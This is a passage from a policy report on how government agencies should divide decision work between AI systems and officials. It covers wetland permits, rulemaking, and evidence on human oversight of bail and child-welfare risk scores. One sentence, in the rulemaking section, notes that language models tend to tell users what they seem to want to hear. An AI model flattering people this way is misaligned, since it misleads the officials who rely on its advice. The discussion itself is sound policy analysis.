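Claimants must first discover that the agency used AI. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a British parliamentary report, found that people are often unaware of AI systems that affect them, and called the relevant law "patchy and confused". The minister in *Lavender* stated in the decision letter that the objection from agriculture was decisive, but the planning officer might not mention the model at all.

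## Choosing what the AI does at each step of a decision

An agency that approves "AI for permits" leaves the system's role vague. The same language model can find a regulation, summarise the objections to a housing scheme or recommend refusing it, and these uses take very different amounts of judgement away from the official. It is better for the agency to decide separately what the system may do at each step.

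### Eight roles, from search to decision

The table lists the possible roles roughly in order of their influence on the outcome.

| Role | What speaks for it | What it takes from the official | Acceptable when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve documents | Searches thousands of pages in seconds | Familiarity with what else is in the archive | The official can open the originals and search by other means |
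| Summarise evidence | Makes a long file readable in the time available | The choice of what deserves attention | Each point links to its source, and staff regularly compare summaries with full files |
| Predict | Is often more accurate and consistent than an unaided guess | Practice in judging how cases turn out | Staff have tested the forecasts on local cases, and the official sees how uncertain they are |
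| List options with consequences | Turns up alternatives that a busy official may miss | Part of the framing of the problem | The official can add options and question the stated consequences |
| Recommend one option | Saves time and treats similar cases alike | The first weighing of the interests | An authorised person has set the criteria, or somebody can check the answer |
| Draft the decision and reasons | Saves hours of writing | The thinking that writing requires | The official has already written down the outcome and the main reasons |
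| Decide subject to objection | Clears backlogs and frees staff for doubtful cases | The decision, unless the official steps in | A rule or a checkable fact settles the case, and objecting is as easy as agreeing |
| Decide alone | Is fast, cheap and the same for everyone | Everything except the design and later correction | The law allows it, a rule settles the outcome, and a person can reopen the case |

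The AI's role changes most when it goes from listing options to recommending one. If a system reports that one layout provides 40 homes and destroys four hectares of marsh, while another provides 25 homes and destroys one hectare, the official still has to decide whether 15 more homes are worth three more hectares. If the system recommends one of the layouts, the recommendation already includes an answer to that question.

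An official can change the outcome whether the system recommends a decision or makes one subject to objection. If the official does nothing, a recommendation leaves the application undecided, but a decision subject to objection takes effect.

An agency buying older software largely settled the software's role when it chose the product, because a flood model, for example, cannot recommend refusing an application. A language model will go from summarising objections to weighing them if somebody adds "and do they outweigh the benefits?" to the prompt. An agency that has approved only summaries therefore needs to control the prompts as well as the product.

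### Five questions for each step

These questions help to choose among the roles:

- Can somebody check the answer with less effort than it would take to work it out afresh?
- Does the law leave the official a choice?
- Can the agency reverse a mistake, and would it find out in time?
- Would the answer benefit some people at the expense of others?
- Is this case like the ones on which staff tested the system?

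The first question mentions effort because some answers can be checked in principle but take too much effort to check in practice. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (Ascher, 2026) advises agencies not to use a language model where checking its work would take as much effort as doing the work themselves. For example, a lawyer can easily confirm that a model is right about a single court ruling, but would find it much harder to confirm that a rule is consistent with every relevant precedent.

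A good answer to one question does not make up for a bad answer to another. Surveyors can check where a wetland ends, but the wetland is hard to restore once builders have filled it. Someone should therefore check a disputed boundary before the agency grants the permit, however accurate the mapping software is on average. Where the law leaves a choice and interests conflict, the system should normally do no more than list options.

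Typicality is the hardest of these to build into a process, because a system may give an unusual case an ordinary-looking answer. Karanicolas (2024) warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement* that AI systems typically deal poorly with borderline cases, where the decision could reasonably go either way. Agencies need signals other than the system's answer to show that a case is unusual, such as missing data, disagreement between two models, or an applicant's explanation of why the usual assumptions do not fit.

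Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, considers only how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. An algorithm is trustworthy if rigorous, open tests have shown that it is accurate and fair enough for the stakes. Green would let a trustworthy algorithm do most or all of the work when the decision needs little discretion, and would leave the decision to people alone when it needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy. In mixed cases, Green says people should decide by default, and an agency should add the algorithm only if research on that particular use shows that it improves their decisions.

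Green argues for keeping algorithms out of discretionary decisions because they apply predetermined rules. That description doesn't fit language models well, so the main reason to limit the AI's role in the wetland permit decision is now the district engineer's authority.

### The permit, divided

The following table shows how the five questions divide the work on the contested wetland permit between the AI and officials. It adds two steps, sorting applications and summarising objections, to the six described earlier.

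| Step | What the AI may do | What people do | Main consideration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort applications | Check that forms are complete and suggest a queue | Read a random sample from every queue | Nobody may notice a sorting mistake |
| Gather facts | Map the likely wetland from aerial images and find earlier surveys | Visit the site if the boundary could affect the outcome | Checkable, but hard to reverse |
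| Predict effects | Forecast flooding, with a range | Choose the area and period, and test the forecasts on past floods | Partly checkable in advance |
| Summarise objections | Group the letters, with a link to each | Read the letters behind each major point and a sample of the rest | Omissions are hard to see |
| Interpret the legal test | Find the regulation and relevant rulings | A lawyer reads them and advises on their meaning | One ruling is easy to check, but completeness is not |
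| Weigh the interests | Set out several options and their consequences | The district engineer decides how much each factor matters here | The law leaves a choice, and interests conflict |
| Decide | Nothing | The district engineer grants, refuses or adds conditions | Only the engineer has the authority |
| Give reasons | Look for factual errors and missing factors in the written reasons | The official who weighed the interests writes them | The reasons should be the ones that led to the decision |

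Some agencies would also want the system to recommend an outcome. A second opinion might well help an official who has already formed a view, and the Corps could test this in a trial. But the official would not know how much weight to give a recommendation that nobody can check.

This division would be excessive for routine work. The Corps has already set the conditions of its nationwide permits, so software could confirm that most projects meet them and pass the rest to an officer.

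### Full automation and no AI at all

Some decisions justify full automation. Suppose a statute pays a fixed heating grant to everyone over 75 whose taxable income is below a stated amount. The tax office already has each person's age and income, the law leaves officials no choice, and the agency can correct an underpayment later. One pensioner's grant does not reduce another's. An official who reviewed every payment would add delay and probably some mistakes, and Green accepts that too much human involvement could make such decisions worse.

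The agency can treat payments and refusals differently, because a wrongful payment costs the public a modest sum, but someone wrongly refused may go through the winter without heating. The software could pay every clear claim and send doubtful refusals to a person. A lawyer should also check how the programmers interpreted the statute.

Other decisions are better made without any AI. A board that hears a dozen complaints a year against doctors has too few cases to test a system on, and its members can read every file themselves. Green also proposes "red lines" around uses that governments should ban however well the system performs. Critics of police facial recognition, for example, object to the surveillance itself, so a more accurate system would not satisfy them. A legislature should decide where to draw such lines. An agency that rejects an algorithm can still change its existing methods,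 for example by publishing guidelines or asking a second person to review each case.

### Early steps that settle late ones

A tool that has little influence on how officials decide cases can still strongly influence which cases they see. The U.S. Environmental Protection Agency worked with the University of Chicago on a trial system for choosing which facilities to inspect. According to Karanicolas, it improved detection of violations of a federal waste law by 47%. Inspectors cannot visit every site, so this improvement is a good reason to use prediction. People still control every later step, from the inspection to any prosecution, but they will never deal with a violation at a facility the system ranked too low for a visit.

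What the system is set to maximise matters here too. If it maximises the number of violations found, it may send inspectors to ten firms with incomplete paperwork instead of one with a leaking tank.

Such systems learn from earlier enforcement, so they may miss new kinds of wrongdoing. Firms may also learn what attracts attention and avoid it, perhaps by buying the information from a contractor or employee. An agency can make this harder by changing the model regularly or adding some randomness, but Karanicolas points out that this also makes the system harder for outsiders to interpret. Staff may also lose expertise as they rely more on the system. Letting inspectors choose some of the visits would keep them in practice.

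Summaries can have a similar effect. Suppose 300 people object to the housing scheme and 180 mention flooding. One is a retired engineer who has measured a culvert downstream and found it half the size shown on the plans. A summary could correctly report that 60% of objectors are worried about flooding and leave out the one letter that might change the forecast. An official can reject a recommendation, but cannot ask about a letter they don't know exists. One remedy is to have the system list separately every letter that disputes a specific fact in the application.

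### Rulemaking, the hard case

When an American federal agency makes a regulation, it usually publishes a proposal, invites public comments and then issues a final rule with its legal and policy reasons. Ascher (2026), in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, notes that a proposal can draw hundreds of thousands of comments or more and that final rules often run to hundreds of pages. Courts can strike down a poorly reasoned rule. Rulemaking therefore involves both large amounts of text, which language models process quickly, and value judgements that bind everyone the rule covers.

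In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation planned to use Google's Gemini model to draft rules. The department's rules cover aircraft, gas pipelines and trains that carry toxic chemicals. At a demonstration the month before, a presenter had told staff that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, thought a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and wanted rules ready for White House review within 30 days of the initial idea. According to notes of a meeting, Zerzan told colleagues that the department did not even need a very good rule and said, "We want good enough." One employee understood that the staff's future job would be to proofread.

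Speed matters because complex rules can take months or years to write, and a late safety rule can lead to deaths, just as a bad one can. But a 20-minute draft saves little time if experts then need months to check it, and the department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers. The document Gemini produced at the demonstration also seemed to lack the text of the regulation itself, which newer models would probably include. Even then, it would be unclear when in those 20 minutes anyone would decide how much cost a given gain in safety justifies.

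The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team initially led by Elon Musk, wanted to use AI to repeal rules. A Washington Post report excerpted in Public Citizen's *WaPo* describes a plan to rely mostly on an automated tool, with some feedback from staff, to analyse about 200,000 federal regulations and mark about 100,000 for removal. Dooling notes that DOGE expected this to take 7% of the usual human involvement, with lawyers spending 30 minutes on each proposed and final rule.

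*SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026) includes instructions for how staff at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) would review the tool's proposals. The tool put each section of a regulation in a row of a spreadsheet and indicated whether a statute required it. Staff could agree, disagree or exclude the section from the review, but the proposed deletions were "the default case". Staff had to write three or four sentences to keep a section that the tool had marked for deletion, but only about one to delete a section that it had marked to keep.

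DOGE promised in its slides that agency teams would make all the decisions. A HUD spokesperson quoted in The Daily Beast's *DOGE Goons Use AI to Delete Hundreds of Federal Regulations* likewise denied any intention to replace staff judgement. But a section marked for deletion would stay on the list unless somebody had the time and confidence to defend it, so the tool came close to making the decision on those sections, subject to staff objections.

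Some of the tool's criteria concerned legal authority, which a lawyer can check for each section, and one HUD employee reported errors on this point. Others concerned whether a rule's costs appeared to outweigh its public benefits, or whether it unjustifiably impeded innovation. A president may decide that agencies should regulate less, and DOGE derived its criteria partly from an executive order, but the tool would still have had to judge what each protection was worth.

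DOGE also allowed lawyers 12 minutes to analyse and respond to more than 100,000 comments, a task it thought normally took them ten hours. A former Labor Department employee quoted in FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* recalled that the process often took weeks. It is unclear from the records whether HUD changed any rule because of the tool. A narrower version of the tool would be easier to defend. It could search only for regulations that refer to repealed statutes, which Dooling lists among the more modest uses, and leave each rule in place unless an official chose to remove it.

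Ascher suggests that agencies treat a language model like a junior employee. It can review the literature, set out competing views, argue against a proposal and improve the prose, but staff must check the results and should not generate more text than they have time to evaluate. Because models tend to tell users what they seem to want to hear, Ascher also suggests that staff ask for counterarguments before any conclusion and show reviewers the prompts as well as the answers.

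Dooling is stricter about prose and would not let a model write the preamble in which an agency explains its rule, because the agency has a duty to give reasons. Deciding passage by passage may be more practical. A model could draft a description of how existing pipeline valves work, because an engineer can check it against the manuals. If the department accepts a cheaper valve that fails more often, the people who accepted it should write the passage explaining why.

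It is harder to decide what AI should do with public comments. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention already uses a generative AI tool to analyse them, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*. Ascher is unsure whether this is wise, because an agency must respond to every significant comment and may be able to verify a summary only by reading all the comments. An agency could instead test the tool on past rulemakings, or compare its summary with a sample of comments that staff have independently judged significant. These tests would show how often the tool misses something important, but not whether it has done so in the current rulemaking.

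Outsiders currently cannot tell which of these tasks an agency has given to a model. In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026), Dooling calls policy decisions "human terrain" but says agencies do not acknowledge using AI in specific rules. People who suspect that a model made a policy choice therefore don't know which rule to challenge.

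### Who approves the division

Whoever divides the work between officials and the AI determines how much judgement officials keep, so neither the supplier nor the team that wants the system should approve the division alone. Green proposes a two-stage process for high-stakes uses, partly because evidence suggests people oversee algorithms poorly. The process would also hold the leaders who adopt a system accountable for it, rather than the clerk who failed to catch its mistake.

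In the first stage, the agency writes a report that justifies using the algorithm in this decision. If people will work with the algorithm, the report must include evidence that they can oversee it as intended and that it improves their decisions. Green suggests starting with laboratory experiments on members of the public, which are quick and carry little risk, and then testing the officials who would use the system. The agency must also plan how to monitor officials' use of the algorithm afterwards.

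In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the report, and the agency may not use the algorithm until it has approval. Green's model for local government is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Before using any surveillance technology, city departments there must report on its uses and effects and, after discussion at a public meeting, obtain the city council's approval. State and federal agencies could follow the procedure for making regulations.

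The obvious objection is that this would be slow and costly. Green intends to put a heavier burden on agencies, and the procedure can take years for a regulation, so a model might be out of date before its review is finished. Meanwhile, officials would go on making whatever mistakes the system could have prevented. Reviewing the AI applications that agencies have already adopted would also take a long time. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) cites a survey which found that by 2024, 59% of state and local government employees worked for an agency that had made an AI application available.

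Federal agencies might be unable to complete the first stage. Green expects them to examine an algorithm's source code and training data, but a contributor to Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, argues that the rules for buying commercial products are poorly suited to making suppliers disclose how they trained a model. An agency could instead test the model's behaviour, which would provide weaker evidence than Green wants but much better evidence than the supplier's word.

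Approval would take considerably less work if the public body approved roles instead of products. A council could allow planning staff to use a model to summarise objections but not to recommend outcomes, and specify the tests that any model must pass. Staff could then switch to another model that passed the tests, and would need the council's approval only to give it a larger role. Agencies that do the same work could share the experiments. Document search might need no public review, whereas a system that recommends whether to remove children from their families would justify a long one.

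A council's public approval does not guarantee a good decision, because its members may not understand what they are approving. They would find a one-page table like the one for the wetland permit easier to judge than a technical report, and residents could object to a particular row.

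## How officials respond to algorithmic advice

Any division of work between officials and AI relies on officials to use the advice, check it and depart from it when they should. Researchers have tested whether officials do so, mainly in American courts and child protection offices, where the advice is usually a risk score. The officials they studied often departed from the advice, though frequently in the wrong cases. Some evidence suggests that seeing a score also changed how much weight they gave to risk.

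### What oversight policies ask of people

Green surveyed 41 oversight policies, of which 20 restrict decisions made solely by automated means. Fourteen emphasise that an official keeps discretion, and ten of these concern risk tools in American criminal justice and child protection. Seven require the human contribution to be "meaningful".

Those seven expect officials to be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works and consider everything else that matters. Green found little support for any of these expectations. Judges in most places can already overrule a risk score, but they tend to make matters worse when they do. In experiments, explanations of a prediction did not help people use it better, and sometimes made them trust it more when it was wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking, persists even after training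 and explicit instructions to verify the output. Police in London using a live facial recognition system judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

Green explains this by arguing that checking a decision can be harder than making it. An agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to pick out the algorithm's bad predictions. This argument is persuasive for forecasts but less so for errors of fact. Catherine Taylor lost her housing assistance because of such an error, which a person found by looking into the result.

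Green draws on published studies without combining their results statistically. Hemmer and colleagues (2021) counted more systematically, finding 53 articles that compared the performance of people alone, an algorithm alone, and people with the algorithm's help. People with help did best in only 16. In many of the others, they may still have done better than people alone, which is the comparison that matters where the law doesn't let the algorithm decide.

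### A randomised trial in bail hearings

Some of the best field evidence comes from Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing there, a judge decides whether to release an arrested person on a signed promise to return (a signature bond) or require cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses the person's age and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. Another formula turns the scores into a recommendation.

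In the trial reported in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), clerks calculated the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in every case but gave the judge a printout only if the case number ended in an even digit. The judge always had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and sometimes heard about the person's job and family. The early results cover 1,891 cases from the first year, each followed for 12 months. The judge granted 705 signature bonds in the 943 cases without a printout and 705 in the 948 cases with one.

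The score made almost no difference by that measure. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compares each decision with the PSA's recommendation, including recommendations the judge never saw.

| Recommendation and decision | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Both favoured a signature bond | 510 (54.1%) | 543 (57.3%) |
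| PSA recommended cash bail, judge granted a signature bond | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| PSA recommended a signature bond, judge required cash bail | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |
| Both favoured cash bail | 149 (15.8%) | 173 (18.2%) |
| Total agreement | 659 (69.9%) | 716 (75.5%) |

Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by about 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. When the PSA recommended cash bail, the judge required it in 43% of cases without seeing the recommendation and in 52% after seeing it. The score therefore seems to have affected who had to post bail more than how many people did. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges with the score followed it 70% of the time, but the trial's table gives 75.5%, and about 70% is how often the judge agreed with the recommendations without having seen them.

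It is harder to establish whether the decisions improved. Ben-Michael and colleagues count a decision as correct if the judge required cash bail from someone who would otherwise have missed court or offended, or granted a signature bond to someone who would have done neither. Nobody can observe how a person who had to post bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Random assignment solves part of this problem. Suppose 700 of every 1,000 people in each group would behave well on a signature bond. If the judge alone releases 560 of them on a signature, and the judge with the score releases 580, the score has spared 20 people unnecessary bail. The researchers can calculate this difference without knowing the total of 700, because random assignment should make that total about the same in both groups.

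The judge made about as many errors with the score as without it, with no significant change in unnecessary bail or missed misconduct, overall or for any group of defendants by race or sex. The researchers could estimate only a range for how many errors the score would have made alone, because nobody in the trial followed it automatically. Even so, the score alone would clearly have imposed more unnecessary bail than the judge did with or without it. They generally found no significant difference in missed misconduct.

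Whether the judge or the score is preferable still depends on how bad each error is. For missed court dates, the results favour the judge alone if unnecessary bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. For new violent crime, the minimum ratio is 0.35. Below these ratios the evidence is inconclusive, and it did not clearly favour the score at any ratio from 0.01 to 100. Choosing the ratio is the same value judgement that a board makes when it sets a threshold.

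The trial has several limits. Its results come from about 40% of enrolled cases. The same judge decided cases with and without printouts, and may have learned to anticipate the score, which would make the score's effect look smaller. The law also required the judge to consider ties to the community, so a decision counted as a prediction error may have been reasonable. Imai and colleagues found signs that the score made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high scores, but they call this evidence only suggestive.

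### What happens when judges overrule the score

An override is a decision that departs from the system's recommendation. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied overrides by 62 American bail judges. Because cases were randomly assigned to judges, they could estimate how each judge's overrides compared with the algorithm. When overruling the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it did, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

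The successful judges seem to have known which extra information to use. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, they were less likely to release defendants whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The less successful judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although such an address is a weak predictor of whether someone will misbehave before trial. These explanations are tentative because there were only 62 judges, and few of them were in the more successful group.

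Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also discuss a simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), who trained a machine-learning model on bail cases. Following the model's release recommendations could have reduced crime, mostly missed court dates, by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%. Judges gave too much weight to the current charge, often releasing high-risk people who faced a minor charge and treating low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious. A second model, trained only to imitate the judges, also outperformed them, presumably because it left out whatever made a judge treat similar people differently from one day to the next.

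The judge in Wisconsin did better than the score, while most judges elsewhere did worse than an algorithm. This may be partly because the studies used different algorithms, and the PSA is a simple points score. Angelova and colleagues also assessed judges on their overrides, whereas the Wisconsin comparison covered every decision. One judge's performance is weak evidence of how another will perform, and an agency has no reason to assume that its own officials belong to the best 10%.

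Officials can also override advice more often for some groups than for others. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), a study of judges' resistance to a risk tool, reports that when Kentucky introduced a pretrial score as a bail reform, judges ignored recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants. Racial disparities grew, and the total number of releases did not rise. In Virginia, judges using a sentencing tool gave Black defendants harsher sentences than other defendants with the same score.

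Virginia's judges also systematically departed from the tool's recommendations for young people, which would have lengthened their sentences. Being young may predict reoffending, but it can also be a reason for leniency, because many people think the young are less to blame for what they do. An auditor who compared these sentences only with later offences would count some of the judges' value judgements as bad predictions.

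### Where the evidence on judges stands

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. They cite a review of 22 observational studies that found less incarceration where courts used the tools, with an odds ratio of 0.63, which would reduce a detention rate of 50% to about 39%. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and the randomised trial found no such effect. A separate review of 21 articles found little evidence that the tools worsened racial disparities overall, despite the results from Kentucky and Virginia.

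In their review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see no sign that judges rely too much on the tools. In Virginia, the recommendations influenced judges less over time. These findings should reassure people who fear that judges will stop thinking, but disappoint those who expect large benefits from the tools. The review's search was not exhaustive, and most of its evidence comes from a few tools in American courts.

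In one review of six pretrial tools, the AUC ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. An AUC of 0.7 means that, if someone picks at random one defendant who goes on to misbehave and one who does not, the tool gives the first a higher score about 70% of the time. Random scoring would do so 50% of the time. Judges are sensible to treat such a score as one consideration among several, even if they then depart from it in the wrong cases.

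Judges are also unusual officials. They work in public, are used to defending their conclusions, and many dislike being told what to do. A benefits clerk with 60 files to finish by Friday may be easier to sway.

### Call workers who saw the wrong score

The strongest evidence that ordinary staff can resist bad advice comes from a software fault in the Allegheny County screening tool. Call workers have seen the tool's scores since August 2016 when deciding which families to investigate. For a time, faulty database queries entered zeros for some of a family's records, so the tool displayed the wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* compares the scores workers saw with the scores they should have seen for 11,802 referrals.

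The tool changed which referrals the workers investigated. After its introduction, they investigated 71% of the highest-risk cases, up from 58%. The share of all referrals they investigated stayed at about 45%, probably because the agency investigates as many cases as its resources allow.

The workers did not simply follow the score. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those whose true score was higher than the one displayed, and only about 30% of the rest. Their choices proved fairly sound. Social workers opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose scores were understated, compared with 15% of the other families they visited in that score range.

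Overstated scores were harder to resist. The tool labelled the highest-scoring cases "mandatory", and workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate them. Workers investigated 66% of all the cases with this label, but still 57% of those that had it by mistake. Some of the wrongly labelled families may have needed a visit anyway. Below the top scores, workers showed little sign of discounting a score that was too high.

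These results do not show that anyone noticed the fault. The workers had heard the call and could open the original records, which were correct, so they may have formed their own view of the family. Having learned the job before the tool existed probably helped them. The researchers ask whether people who start after the tool was introduced will do as well. They also suspect that showing workers only the score helped. If the tool had displayed its inputs, workers might have spotted the zeros, or they might have trusted the display and never opened the records.

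The study has limits. Many of the wrong scores were only slightly wrong, and the corrected score is still just a prediction. Opening a case is also another official's judgement, not proof that a child was in danger. Green accepts that the staff caught many errors, but cites other research in which an algorithm's mistakes made experts' judgements worse.

### Too much reliance and too little

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. In an error of commission, a person acts on a bad recommendation despite evidence against it. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, in which people ignore useful advice after seeing that the system can be wrong. Circumstances affect which tendency is more likely.

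Research summarised in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* links automation bias to complex tasks and time pressure. The bias also depends on people's experience and their confidence in their own decisions, and it weakens when they expect to be held accountable for the result. Aversion to algorithms grows when people see an algorithm repeat the same mistake, cannot see how it works or have no control over it. People will give up some accuracy for some control.

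The kind of question also matters. Most studies of automation bias involve diagnosis, such as finding a fault in an aircraft or a disease in a patient, where the answer already exists and the person could find it. Most studies of aversion involve predicting what people will do, where every forecaster is sometimes wrong. An agency should therefore probably worry more about officials blindly accepting advice when AI searches files or checks eligibility, and more about them stubbornly rejecting it when AI forecasts behaviour. This is only a rough guide, because the two groups of studies also differ in other ways.

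Some officials follow or ignore advice depending on whom it concerns. In selective adherence, people follow advice that fits their prior beliefs and ignore advice that does not. In two experiments, participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. They were no more inclined to accept it from an algorithm than from a human expert, so the experiments did not support automation bias. The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants tended to follow the advice when it predicted poor performance by a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority, and again the source of the advice, human or algorithm, made no significant difference.

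Selective adherence is a particular problem for agencies that adopt an algorithm to reduce prejudice. Even if the advice is the same for everyone, its effects may be unequal because officials accept unfavourable advice about some groups and question it about others. An average can hide this difference, since officials who follow 80% of recommendations overall may follow 95% for one group and 65% for another.

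People can also respond to advice selectively, favouring leniency or severity. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* describes a Maryland study of sentencing recommendations that had been miscalculated by hand. For violent offences, judges tended to accept recommendations that were too low and discount those that were too high.

### What it costs to disagree

An algorithm's recommendation can change an official's decision without changing what the official believes. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases in which judges received a recommendation with cases in which they did not. In borderline cases, a recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. The results fit the idea that recommendations change the personal consequences of a decision for the official who makes it. For example, a judge may get all the blame if a release goes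 wrong, unless they can point to a recommendation that supported it.

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* models this idea mathematically. In the model, an official treats the recommendation as the default and has a reason to follow it beyond any information it contains. A doctor, for instance, may fear the consequences of deviating from a recommended procedure. On this account, training officials to understand a score better would not remove the pressure to follow it, because they may understand it and still not want to be the one who ignored it.

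This may partly explain why a recommendation of leniency had a substantial effect in Albright's study, while the PSA changed little in Wisconsin. The Wisconsin recommendations were often harsher than the judge's decisions. A judge who wants to release more people may welcome advice that makes release easier to defend, and may give little weight to advice to be stricter. But the studies took place in different courts, so this remains a guess.

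The decision to override also depends on how many overrides an agency has the resources for. Pokharel and colleagues model a caseworker who may depart from the standard rule only a limited number of times. With one override and two days left, the caseworker should use it today only if the benefit exceeds the average benefit expected tomorrow. If tomorrow has an even chance of offering no benefit and otherwise offers 10 points on average, the caseworker should save the override unless today's case offers more than 5. Caseworkers who expect a rare emergency should wait longer than those whose cases are similar.

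Records from homelessness services in St. Louis show that caseworkers departed from the usual assignments more often to send people to programmes where places had just become free. They also departed from them more often on Mondays and early in the financial year, although staffing and the timing of arrivals could explain that. Pokharel and colleagues inferred the usual rule from past assignments, and the caseworkers were never shown it as advice. The study therefore cannot show how they would respond to an algorithm's advice, but it suggests that an official may override a rule in a quiet week and follow it in a busy one, even with the same opinion of the case.

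### How a score changes what officials weigh

Most of these studies measure whether advice improves predictions. For value judgements, it matters more whether advice also changes how officials weigh one aim against another, and according to Green, it does. Green and Chen (2021) and two other research teams ran experiments with simulated bail and sentencing decisions. Participants across the experiments included judges, law students and members of the public. Those who saw a risk assessment gave risk more weight relative to other considerations, without realising it.

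A risk score could change a judge's decision without changing the judge's estimate of the risk. Suppose a judge rates a defendant's risk at 4 out of 10 and the harm to the defendant's family from detention at 5 out of 10. With equal weights, the harm counts for 2.5 and the risk for 2, so the judge releases the defendant. If seeing a printed risk score leads the judge to give risk 60% of the weight, the risk counts for 2.4 and the harm for 2, so the defendant stays in jail. The judge still rates the risk at 4 out of 10, so testing the judge's predictions would not reveal the change.

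This finding complicates the principle that AI should inform a judgement but not make it. The experiments suggest that the fact an algorithm supplies affects the weights an official applies, which weakens the defence that the algorithm supplies only the fact and the official supplies the weights. The experiments used simulated cases, and real judges with a defendant in front of them may be harder to influence. The Wisconsin results are consistent with a small shift in weights or with none, since a score could make judges agree with it more often by changing either their predictions or the weight they give to risk.

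In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, provided that they kept their discretion and the score did not determine the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so a score that never changes a sentence is pointless. That is correct, but a score could legitimately change a sentence by correcting the judge's estimate of the risk. The change would be harder to justify if the score led the judge to give less weight to rehabilitation, and a judge who is unaware of that effect cannot report it in the reasons for the sentence.

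Officials may be especially open to this influence when the law gives them a long list of factors. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review evidence that judges simplify such lists. In one experiment on bail, a rule with only two factors best described how 75.5% of the participants decided. American federal courts say they apply tests of up to 13 factors when deciding whether a trademark would confuse consumers, but only two seem to affect the result. The wetland regulation lists about twenty factors, and if district engineers also rely on only a few, software that quantifies flood risk but not "aesthetics" could influence which ones.

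### Written advice from language models

The officials in these studies mostly received a number or a short recommendation from a simple formula. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one advanced machine-learning tool in use for predicting crime, at Pennsylvania's parole board. A language model can read the whole file and give a conclusion with reasons, so the findings about scores may not apply to language models.

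Ben-Michael and colleagues did test a language model on the Wisconsin cases, but only by itself. They gave Llama 3, an open model from Meta, the information that the PSA uses and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. It required unnecessary bail much more often than the judge did and made more errors overall. Llama 3 is now an old model, and it did not have the police officer's account or anything the lawyers said in court. The researchers also told it to require bail if the risks were "too high", but did not specify a threshold. Some of its severity may therefore reflect a threshold that nobody chose, and a more capable model given the same prompt would also have to supply its own.

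For officials, the most important difference between written advice and a risk score is probably that written advice gives reasons. Green cites research in which explanations increased people's trust in an algorithm even when the explanations had no basis in how it worked. An official can disagree with a score just by forming a different view, but may feel obliged to rebut two pages of competent prose that they disagree with. The prose could also change how much weight officials give to each consideration, as a score does, by discussing some at length and others in a sentence.

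Language models may also remove some of the conditions that helped the call workers in Allegheny County, who had listened to the call and could consult the original records. An official who reads only a model's summary has no separate impression of the case to compare with the recommendation. But a model given the whole file should be less likely to miss something important, so officials may have fewer good factual reasons to overrule it.

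People usually learn how far to trust a forecaster by seeing forecasts fail. A judge hears when a released defendant misses court, and a child-welfare call worker may hear when a child is reported again. An official gets no such feedback after a model recommends protecting habitat over building homes, and so could go on relying on the model too much or too little for years.

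## Giving the official the means to disagree

An agency cannot give officials much feedback on their value judgements, but it can change the conditions in which they read the advice. Two European regulators published guidance on this in 2025. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, argues in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the agency should presume that the decisions are automated. It should then treat the system as if it were operating alone and set up effective oversight. Under this presumption, the agency has to find evidence that its officials are thinking for themselves. The EDPS does not present the presumption as an interpretation of the law, so an agency can adopt it without waiting to learn whether the *SCHUFA* judgment applies to it.

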